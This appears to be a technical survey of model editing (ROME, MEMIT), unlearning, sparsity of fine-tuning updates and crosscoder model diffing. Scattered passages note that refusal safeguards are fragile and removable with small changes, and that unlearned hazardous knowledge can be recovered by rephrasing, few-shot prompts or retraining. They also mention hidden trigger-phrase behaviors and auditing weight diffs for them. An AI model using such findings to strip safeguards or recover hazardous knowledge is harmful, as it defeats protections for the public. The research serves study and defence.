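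A ROME edit adds a matrix to the weights of one layer. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) points out that this added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. In GPT-2 XL the edited matrix has about 10 million entries, and a single edit can change all of them, so the edit is dense in weights even though it is sparse in layers and in singular values.

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds the change that each fact requires at layer 8. It then edits the layers in order, with layer 3 supplying a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, so that each layer contributes about equally. The update to each layer is

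Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, R holds the gaps between the desired and current outputs, and C₀ is a weighted version of ROME's C that protects existing associations. Each new fact can add one to the rank of Δ, so a batch of thousands of edits need not be low-rank at all.

After 10,000 question-answering edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed. After 10,000 consecutive edits with ROME, it gave the new answer only 21.0% of the time, below the unedited model's 26.4%, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

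### Whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit

ROME and MEMIT edit layers selected from average tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing also predicts the success of individual edits. It traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of them, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

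They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at each of nine layers separately. For each fact and layer, they compared two numbers. The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers centered on that layer. The rewrite score was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise, so an edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 would score 0.5.

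Hase and colleagues concluded that edit success is essentially unrelated to where tracing locates the fact. If edits work best where a fact is stored, rewrite scores should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

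ROME's success may have made this test less informative. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. The researchers largely addressed this problem by also testing MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning, and other tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2%.

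Tracing helped most when the edited model had to produce the correct answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses, a task of little practical value. It helped less with erasing facts, where knowing a fact's location would seem most useful. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and another way of locating facts. All the tests used short factual prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters, so the results could differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

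### How an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Hase and colleagues suggest that finding where a representation carries information about the answer, as tracing does, is different from finding where a change can alter the answer, as editing does. Tracing was still useful to researchers, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens.

Hase and colleagues also propose that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere. A strong enough signal from one layer could outweigh what five or ten others add to the residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, citing evidence that reordering a transformer's layers can have little effect. Hase and colleagues are less sure, because swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage,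 which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

Later work supports the idea of overriding. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a single set of weights that ROME edits have in common. They made 3,000 separate edits and trained one mask to set some entries of the edited matrix to zero, so that the model would again prefer the original answer. They applied the same mask to edits not used in training. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the matrix reversed 82% of these edits. In Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing the same share reversed 79%, and in Qwen2.5 7B, zeroing 15.3% reversed 68%.

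The mask contained no information about the unseen facts, so the original answers must still have been available in the edited models. Holmov and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 XL, the edited block pushed toward the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it had toward the original one. Attention in later layers picked up this signal, while the later MLP blocks processed the original fact much as before. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

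The mask is a sparse description of what the edits share, though 10% of this matrix in GPT-2 XL is still about a million weights. The mask left roughly a fifth to a third of ROME's unseen edits in place, so suppression may not explain every edit.

### Sufficient and exclusive locations

A single successful edit shows that a small change to the model is enough to alter a behavior, but not that the behavior resides only in the edited part. Establishing that it resides only there also requires showing that equally good edits elsewhere fail and that the behavior does not return through another mechanism.

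*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests whether edits fail when they are made outside the location a method has identified. It studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. An earlier method uses probes to pick the 16 heads that best separate true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. This made the model more truthful, and it worked much better on the selected heads than on random ones. By the usual standard, that would be good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

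Wang and Veitch suspected that the fixed vectors were poor edits, especially for heads with low probe accuracy, so they used preference training to find the best edit for any chosen set of heads. On the 16 selected heads, the optimized edit worked about as well as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. But optimized edits to 16 random heads were often just as good. Edits to 5 of 24 single heads chosen at random, none of which had high probe accuracy, also worked as well.

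Each edit changed the output of only the heads it targeted, but its strength could depend on all the heads in the same layer, so the edits were not fully localized. This may explain some of the success at random locations. The original inference still fails, however, because edits to the selected heads had the same advantage and did no better than random ones at making the model's answers truthful.

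Researchers have found that refusal behavior depends on small parts of a model. A safeguard that a small change can remove is fragile, even if the rest of the network also contributes to it. Deleting dangerous knowledge by editing a small part of a model requires that the knowledge be stored almost entirely in that part, because any copy elsewhere could be recovered.

### Implications of an edited fact

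Someone who believes that the Space Needle is in Paris should also believe that it is in France and that visitors can pay in euros. Changing one fact therefore means changing many of its consequences, which researchers call ripple effects. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) measures, among other things, whether an edit carries over to other names for the subject, whether the model can use it in multi-step reasoning, and whether other facts about the subject stay the same.

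Holmov and colleagues cite several studies in which edits made with ROME and MEMIT did not carry over to related facts. They attribute this to the edits suppressing a fact for some prompts without changing the underlying knowledge, so the model can still draw on the original fact when asked a related question. This is plausible, but the mask experiments tested whether edits could be reversed, not how the models answered related questions.

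An edit may not carry over to another way of asking the same question. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B with three newer methods. One of them, AlphaEdit, builds on ROME and MEMIT but restricts each update to directions that should not change preserved facts. The researchers first asked the model to answer in its own words, then gave it a multiple-choice question that listed both the old and new answers.

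| Method | New answer in the model's own words | New answer in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

Gu and colleagues call the gap for RLEdit and UltraEdit "surface compliance" and argue that these methods teach a model to produce the new answer without replacing the old one in its memory. A model's choice between options is also a behavior, so it can't show what is in the weights. But the gap does show that success on one kind of prompt is weak evidence of success on other kinds.

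AlphaEdit did much better, but it changed the model's predictions on unrelated facts more than the other two methods. It was also less effective at changing the same facts again. After the first round of edits, the model chose the intended answer 79.4% of the time. The researchers then switched the facts to false answers, which the model chose 56.6% of the time. When they switched the facts back, it chose the original targets only 56.8% of the time.

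### Realistic tests and repeated edits

Many of the near-perfect scores for model editing come from lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct Llama 2 7B's wrong answers to questions. Published success rates were around 96%, but the edited models averaged 38.5% when they had to answer as they would in normal use. GRACE and WISE, which keep edits in separate memory modules, lowered the average with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

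The usual tests feed the model the correct answer one token at a time and have it predict the next token, so an early mistake can't affect the rest of the answer. The tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. They would pass an edited model that, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, correctly began with "April 1st" but then wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

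Cutting answers off at the target's length alone made a large difference. On Llama 3 8B, with no instructions in the prompt, 95% of ROME's answers were correct with the cutoff, but only 48% were correct when the model stopped by itself. Adding ordinary task instructions narrowed the gap, to 78% with the cutoff and 56% without it.

Successive edits did far more damage. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another and tested the model at the end. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with a fine-tuning method for comparison:

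| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 successive edits, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% |

After 1,000 edits, the scores of all three methods on unrelated questions were also close to zero. Yang and colleagues found that new edits disrupted earlier ones and that later edits were less effective. MEMIT worked best when it inserted all 1,000 facts in one batch, as it was designed to do, but no method they tested in batches reached 30%.

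The ROME formula suggests one way nearly harmless edits can add up to serious harm. Suppose each edit changes the output for some unrelated key by 10% of its intended change, in a random direction. After 1,000 equally large edits, these side effects would add up to about 0.1 × √1,000, or 3.2 times the size of a single intended change. Some single edits are also harmful. In tests by Holmov and colleagues, ROME edits to GPT-2 XL raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and to more than a million in extreme cases.

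### Removing dangerous knowledge

An edit that only suppresses a fact may be enough to correct an outdated answer, but it is much less useful for removing knowledge of how to make a biological weapon. Unlearning methods aim to remove such knowledge, and some change only part of the network. RMU, for example, retrains a few layers so that text on hazardous subjects produces scrambled activations.

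*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, on questions about hazardous knowledge. Rephrasing the questions or putting five examples in the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Further training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. Because that data did not reteach the hazardous subject, much of the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

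Retraining on the removed subject is harder to interpret, since a model might learn the facts afresh. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) ruled this out by retraining models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asking about others that nobody could guess from the first group. For knowledge from pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

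Such failures may occur partly because the methods target the wrong place. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later extract it for the answer. Causal tracing selects components by their effect on the output. If an edit blocks one route for extracting a fact that is still in the residual stream, an attacker may find another. *Mechanistic Unlearning* therefore hypothesizes that editing the lookup stage should be more robust. This approach still assumes that the fact can be localized, but uses a different test to find the location.

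In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights store a given piece of knowledge, so it is hard to tell whether a method targeted the wrong weights or whether precise targeting doesn't help. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created models in which the location was known. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of 1,200 fictional people, divided into six groups. Data about each group could update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, so the training process imposed the localization.

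The researchers then tried to make the models forget three of the groups. They measured precision by how well signs of targeted change identified the weights that stored the unwanted data. The score was an AUC, where 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, although the model's outputs suggested that it had forgotten the addresses almost completely. An "oracle" method, which used a simple training objective but was given the locations of the weights to change, scored 0.915.

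Boglioni and colleagues next fine-tuned the models to answer questions about other fictional people, then asked 200 times for each forgotten detail. Models treated with AlphaEdit or with MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose which modules to change, leaked many of the email addresses. SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle fewest. But SimNPO protected phone numbers and driver's licenses from this attack as well as the oracle did, so precise targeting may not always be necessary.

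Scattering each group's data over random individual weights puts methods that edit whole components at a disadvantage. But AlphaEdit and MemFlex were no more precise when the researchers looked only inside the components these methods had edited. A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose the location of the data themselves and gave the oracle that exact location. They acknowledge that an ordinary model may not store a memory in so few weights, in which case even perfect localization would find no small part to remove.

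## Measurements of how concentrated fine-tuning is

Ordinary fine-tuning can change any weight, so researchers have measured both how few trainable parameters it needs and how many weights it changes when unrestricted. Some training runs succeed with only a handful of trainable parameters, while unrestricted runs change millions or billions of weights. Reinforcement learning often seems to leave most weights unchanged, but much of this sparsity comes from rounding. The size of a weight change is also a poor predictor of how much behavior changes.

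### LoRA's update formula

LoRA keeps a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the update. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins.

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains all 16.8 million entries. LoRA at rank 16 trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. Its update, BA, can still change every entry of the matrix, but the low rank limits which input directions it acts on. The update has no effect on inputs perpendicular to all 16 rows of A, which span 4,080 independent directions. An ordinary activation nearly always has some component along the other 16, so the update can affect almost any input.

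### Intrinsic dimension

The early evidence that fine-tuning needs few free numbers came from training in a random subspace:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, P is a fixed random matrix, and z is a short list of trained numbers. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length of the shortest z that reaches a chosen level of performance, usually 90% of what full fine-tuning achieves. Aghajanyan and colleagues used this measure in 2021 to argue that language models can be fine-tuned by training few numbers, according to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024). LoRA's inventors then hypothesized that low-rank updates would be enough for fine-tuning.

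Because P is random, nobody has to find the right weights first. Success therefore suggests that good solutions are common near the pretrained weights, not that the task depends on a few particular weights. P can spread the update over every weight in the model, so the update is sparse only in the sense that z is short.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduced TinyLoRA in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. The method adjusts the strongest singular directions of each weight matrix through fixed random matrices, and many weight matrices can share the same few trained numbers. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math problems. With 13 trained numbers, the model's average score on six math benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. With 196, it reached 53.2%, close to the 55.2% from full fine-tuning, which trains all 7.6 billion weights.

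Supervised fine-tuning needed far more trained numbers than reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, training 13 numbers gave 91% accuracy with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised fine-tuning, which worked best with at least a million. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Morris and colleagues give the original model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models at every size, and the paper suggests that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the 13 numbers may mostly have brought out abilities that the model already had.

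### Where LoRA and full fine-tuning differ

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, using the best learning rate for each. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning in supervised training on small and medium datasets. Once a dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, LoRA learned more slowly, and in some settings it also did worse with large batches. In reinforcement learning on math problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning.

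Thinking Machines explains the success of rank 1 by counting information. Supervised training can provide information with every token of an example answer, while a reward provides about one bit per answer, so a run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each provides about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trained parameters, more than enough to store them. This explains why a small update can be sufficient, but it doesn't show that unrestricted training will produce one.

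The number of trained parameters isn't the whole explanation either. In the company's tests, LoRA did worse when applied only to attention matrices than when applied only to MLPs, even though the attention version had slightly more trained parameters (250 million against 240 million).

LoRA's record is weaker on large amounts of new material. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompts with responses or about 20 billion tokens of text. LoRA learned less of the new material but kept more of the model's earlier abilities.

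Full fine-tuning and LoRA can produce quite different models even at equal accuracy. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared each weight matrix's singular vectors, the directions along which it acts, before and after training. After full fine-tuning, the strongest singular vectors still closely resembled the pretrained ones. LoRA introduced what the researchers call intruder dimensions, strong new singular vectors that resembled none of the pretrained ones. In Llama 2 7B, these appeared at LoRA ranks up to 256 but not at rank 2,048.

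Intruder dimensions also affected behavior. When the researchers weakened them after training, the models recovered much of their ability to predict pretraining text and lost little accuracy on the new task. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, but some LoRA settings with nearly the same task accuracy forgot more, so training fewer parameters does not always reduce forgetting.

### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

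LoRA restricts training in advance, but the released models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared were trained without such a restriction. Reinforcement learning still changed only about 5% to 30% of their weights. This held across seven algorithms and ten models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

These sparse updates still change many weights. Five percent of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million weights, over 100 times as many parameters as a rank-1 LoRA trains in a model of similar size. The updates were also nearly full rank, although rank-1 LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. These findings are compatible because a task can have many solutions, and nothing in unrestricted training favors a low-rank one. Rank also counts every nonzero singular value, however small. An update that made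 small random changes to a fifth of a matrix's entries would almost certainly have full rank, so a nearly full-rank update could still have most of its size in a few directions.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the weights that had changed would work as well as training all of them. They ran training once, noted which weights had changed, and repeated it from the original model with all other weights frozen. They did this for DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and for PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps. The restricted models scored slightly higher on average, with 41.9% against 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME.

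The restricted and unrestricted models also had similar weights. Within a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and within 0.0001 all of them did. These figures overstate how closely the trained weights agree, because the frozen weights match almost automatically, since the unrestricted run had barely moved them. If frozen weights make up 80% of the model, an overall match of 94% means that about 70% of the trained weights matched, and 90.5% means about half. A tolerance of 0.0001 is also 200 times the learning rate in these runs, so it could mask much of the change from training. The accuracy results show that the frozen weights could be left untrained without harm, but identifying them took a complete training run.

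Supervised fine-tuning usually changes far more weights than reinforcement learning does. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data, because little has to change when the training answers resemble what the model would write anyway. Supervised training on a model's own successful answers left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those of the original model made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). Some of the comparisons used public models whose training also differed in other ways.

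### Whether the zeros are real

BF16 rounding hides most of the weight changes made by single steps of reinforcement learning. Near 0.02, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Adam, the usual optimizer, typically moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight that starts on a BF16 value needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

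How a change registers depends heavily on the number format. *SparseRL-Sync* reports the share of weights that changed at each update in one reinforcement learning run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Number format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| FP16 | 2.4% |
| BF16 | 0.6% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 has finer spacing at most weight sizes and so registers more of the small changes.

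Rounding explains the zeros after one step better than those after a whole run, because small steps can accumulate in the 32-bit master copy. Over 400 steps in the same direction, the weight in the example could move by 0.0012, or ten times the gap between neighboring values. A weight whose stored value is unchanged at the end must have received smaller steps or steps that largely canceled. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so even a small gradient produces nearly full-sized steps if it is steady, but not if it keeps changing sign.

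The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on the threshold for counting a weight as changed. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. With a threshold of 0.00000001, the unchanged share fell from 96% to 72% in one model and from 81% to 52% in another, but stayed at about 68% in a third. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that any fixed threshold is unreliable because the spacing of BF16 values depends on their size. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 moves past more than 100 BF16 values, yet it counts as unchanged under the 0.00001 threshold.

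Using a test equivalent to exact equality, Zhu and colleagues still found that reinforcement learning left more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did, with a range of 36% to 92% compared with 0.6% to 19%. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36% and 38%, came from two versions of a model with unusually long training, and most of the weights in both had changed.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides the clearest test of the role of precision. Repeating the training in 32-bit precision produced models with the same performance but no sparsity, so the sparsity was unnecessary for learning the task. Zhu and colleagues largely eliminated the sparsity in BF16 by raising the learning rate.

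The learning rate may also explain part of the contrast with supervised fine-tuning, which typically uses higher rates. Miahi and Belilovsky found that reinforcement learning became unstable above a rate of about 0.000005. Reinforcement learning therefore requires rates so low that most single steps are too small to change the weights as stored in BF16.

When an auditor compares two BF16 files, a zero difference means that the stored weights are identical. The zeros don't show that training needed to change only the weights that differ, or even that it didn't update the others.

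### Why the same weights keep changing

Separate training runs of the same model tend to change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model with two random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. The overlap was also above chance when they varied the seed, data and algorithm together.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in five models that others had trained from the same starting point on different data. The weight changes formed stripes along certain rows and columns. They argue that each reinforcement learning step makes only a small change to the model's outputs, and that the structure of the pretrained weights steers this change away from each matrix's strongest directions. They think BF16 rounding makes this tendency more visible but does not create it.

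To test the explanation, they rotated the internal axes of some attention layers. The rotations canceled out, so the model computed the same function from different weights. They then trained it and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others. The positions of the changes therefore depend on the coordinates in which the model stores its function, even if its behavior is identical.

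This test doesn't cleanly separate steering from rounding, because a rotation also alters which weights are small, and small weights need smaller changes to register in BF16. Zhu and colleagues found that changes appeared disproportionately in small weights. Their training experiments further support steering. When they trained only about 70% of the weights, chosen in advance to favor small ones and avoid those most important to the strongest directions, they closely reproduced ordinary training. Training only the weights most important to those directions worked worst, though rounding would also slow the training of any large weights among them.

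Researchers disagree about how evenly the changes are spread over layers. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mostly changes the middle layers, and that supervised fine-tuning also substantially changes the output layer. It uses the fixed threshold of 0.00001, so differences in weight size between layers could contribute to the pattern. There is very little sparsity at the level of whole weight arrays. In the measurements from *SparseRL-Sync*, about 95% of the model's arrays had at least one changed entry at each update. Only some of the model's specialized blocks, called experts, process each token, yet 98% of the experts' weight arrays changed in every one of ten consecutive updates.

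If runs with different data and algorithms change many of the same weights, the location of a change is weak evidence of what the model learned. An auditor who finds a cluster of changed weights would need to compare it with the clusters that harmless training produces in the same base model.

### What a weight diff reveals about behavior

If two sets of weights are identical, the models behave identically when run with the same software and inputs. If the weights are nearly identical, it matters what "nearly" means. For a weight change ΔW and an input x to that matrix,

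‖ΔW x‖ ≤ σ₁ ‖x‖

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of ΔW. A small σ₁ therefore guarantees a small direct change in that matrix's output. The number of changed entries gives no such guarantee, because a single entry can change by any amount.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior substantially even if σ₁ is small for every matrix. Later layers can amplify a change, and a small difference in token scores can change which token the model outputs. If "Sure" has a score of 4.99 and "Sorry" has 5.00, a shift of 0.02 in favor of "Sure" can make the model comply with a request it would have refused.

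An update with few trained numbers limits how much new information training could have added. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits, about enough for six ten-digit phone numbers. If the random matrices were fixed beforehand, an auditor could rule out that this update added a large body of new facts to the model. But the update could still change how the model uses information it already contains, and researchers have used rank-one adapters to make models broadly misaligned. A merely sparse update gives much less assurance because it can still be large. For example, the new values of 350 million changed BF16 weights occupy 700 megabytes.

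The size of a weight change also poorly predicted side effects in an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues. They trained a small network to tell odd from even digits and to classify pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot. The L1 size of the weight change explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, and two other measures of weight change explained 58% each. The KL divergence between the old and new models' output probabilities on the digit task explained 96%. In their language-model experiments, KL divergence explained 71%.

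Forgetting is a broad side effect, however, and comparing outputs can miss a hidden behavior that only a rare phrase triggers. A complete weight diff includes the change behind that behavior regardless of which prompts the auditor tries, so some researchers search weight diffs for hidden behavior. But the number of changed weights doesn't indicate whether such a behavior exists.

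## Comparing released models with crosscoders

Nobody can read the meaning of a weight diff from its millions of numbers. Crosscoders compare activations instead, and aim to describe the difference between two models as a short list of concepts. The original design gave misleading lists. In a test on one chat model, most of the concepts it labeled as new were already in the base model, but the sparsity penalty had hidden their presence there. Newer designs largely avoid this error, but they still leave out much of the difference in behavior, and it is hard to tell how many real changes they miss.

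### From paired activations to a list of differences

A chat model is a base model that developers have fine-tuned to hold conversations. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compared such a pair in four steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record two activations, h_base and h_chat, at the same layer and token.
2. Combine the pair into a single strength f for each latent, using f = ReLU(e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + bias), where the two e vectors are learned.
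3. Rebuild each activation with its own decoder. A latent adds f × d_base to the base reconstruction and f × d_chat to the chat reconstruction, where d_base and d_chat are its directions in the two models.
4. Train all of these parts to minimize

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where ĥ marks a reconstruction and the sum runs over all latents.

A crosscoder compares models by the lengths of each latent's decoder directions, so it can't fix every length at one, as ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually do. Its sparsity penalty instead multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its decoder lengths, so rescaling a latent doesn't lower the penalty.

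Penalizing the sum of the two lengths encourages latents to belong to one model. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Deleting the base direction lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the deletion would lower it only from 1.005 to 1. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this alternative does not produce model-specific latents.

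After training, researchers compare the two lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

½ × [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

which is 0 for a latent that only the base model has, 0.5 for one with equal lengths, and 1 for one that only the chat model has. (The ratio introduced earlier, base length over total length, runs in the opposite direction.) They call a latent chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, which means that its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

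Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Under 1% of the latents were new, which looked like strong evidence that fine-tuning adds few concepts, but the researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific ones.

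The score also doesn't depend on the angle between the two directions. A latent whose directions are equally long but perpendicular scores 0.5 and counts as shared. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents whose directions had very low or negative correlations, and suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

### How the penalty makes an old feature look new

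Suppose a feature is active with strength 1, its true size is 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, and λ is 0.8. For a feature of true size a, the best fitted size d minimizes

(a − d)² + 0.8d

The minimum is at d = a − 0.4, or at zero if a is below 0.4. This is the lasso's soft thresholding, applied to each model separately. The cutoff is λ/2 here because the squared error has no factor of ½. The crosscoder therefore fits the feature as 0 in the base model and 0.6 in the chat model, so the feature appears to be new in the chat model.

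| True size (base, chat) | Fitted size (base, chat) | True score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.3, 1.0 | 0, 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1.0 | 0, 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two features are different, but the crosscoder fits them identically. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The base model's 0.3 remains in that model's reconstruction error, where a further test can detect it.

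A second artifact, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits one concept into separate latents for the two models. Suppose both models represent a concept at strength 2 along the same direction of length 1. One shared latent incurs a penalty of λ × 2 × (1 + 1) = 4λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each at strength 2, together incur 2λ + 2λ = 4λ. The reconstructions are also identical, so the training objective does not favor the shared latent.

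Splitting can even reduce the number of latents needed. If a concept is usually active in both models but sometimes in only one, an accurate description needs three latents: one shared, one base-only and one chat-only. The L1 crosscoder can get the same loss with two, by letting each model's own latent also cover the inputs where the concept is active in both. The "chat-only" latent then represents something unique to the chat model on only some of the inputs that activate it.

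### Testing the labels on Gemma 2 2B

To check for both artifacts, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For each chat-only latent, they ask how much of its chat direction would best explain what is in each model, while keeping its strengths on every input fixed. The multiplier β minimizes

Σ ‖β f d_chat − y‖²

where the sum runs over inputs and y is the quantity to explain. They compute β for the base model and for the chat model, then divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it explains both models about equally.

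They do this with two choices of y. To detect shrinkage, they set y to the error that remains when they leave the latent out of the reconstruction. In the example above, this error is 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. The fitted chat direction has length 0.6, so the multipliers are 0.5 and 1.67. Their ratio, 0.3, is the feature's true relative size.

The test for decoupling sets y to the reconstruction. The resulting reconstruction ratio is high if other latents already supply the same concept to the base model. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction cutoff is looser because overlap with other latents' directions raises the ratio above zero even for a truly new latent.

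They trained an L1 crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web text and conversations. It labeled 3,176 latents as chat-only, but most failed the test. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, and their error ratios reached about 0.5. In 109 pairs, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction. These pairs account for only about 3% of the chat-only latents, so other decoupled concepts are probably spread over several base latents.

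About 60% of the twin pairs were mostly active in different contexts. Some of these pairs reflect real differences between the models, but "new concept" is the wrong description because both models have the concept and use it on different text.

### The BatchTopK remedy

The proposed fix, BatchTopK, replaces the L1 penalty with a direct limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k largest values of f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, it keeps 100,000 values for a batch of 1,000 inputs. Some inputs can use more than 100 latents if others use fewer.

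With BatchTopK, shortening the directions of a latent already in use has no benefit, so the feature in the example can keep its true sizes of 0.3 and 1.0. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because twin latents take up two places in the batch on every input where one shared latent would take up one.

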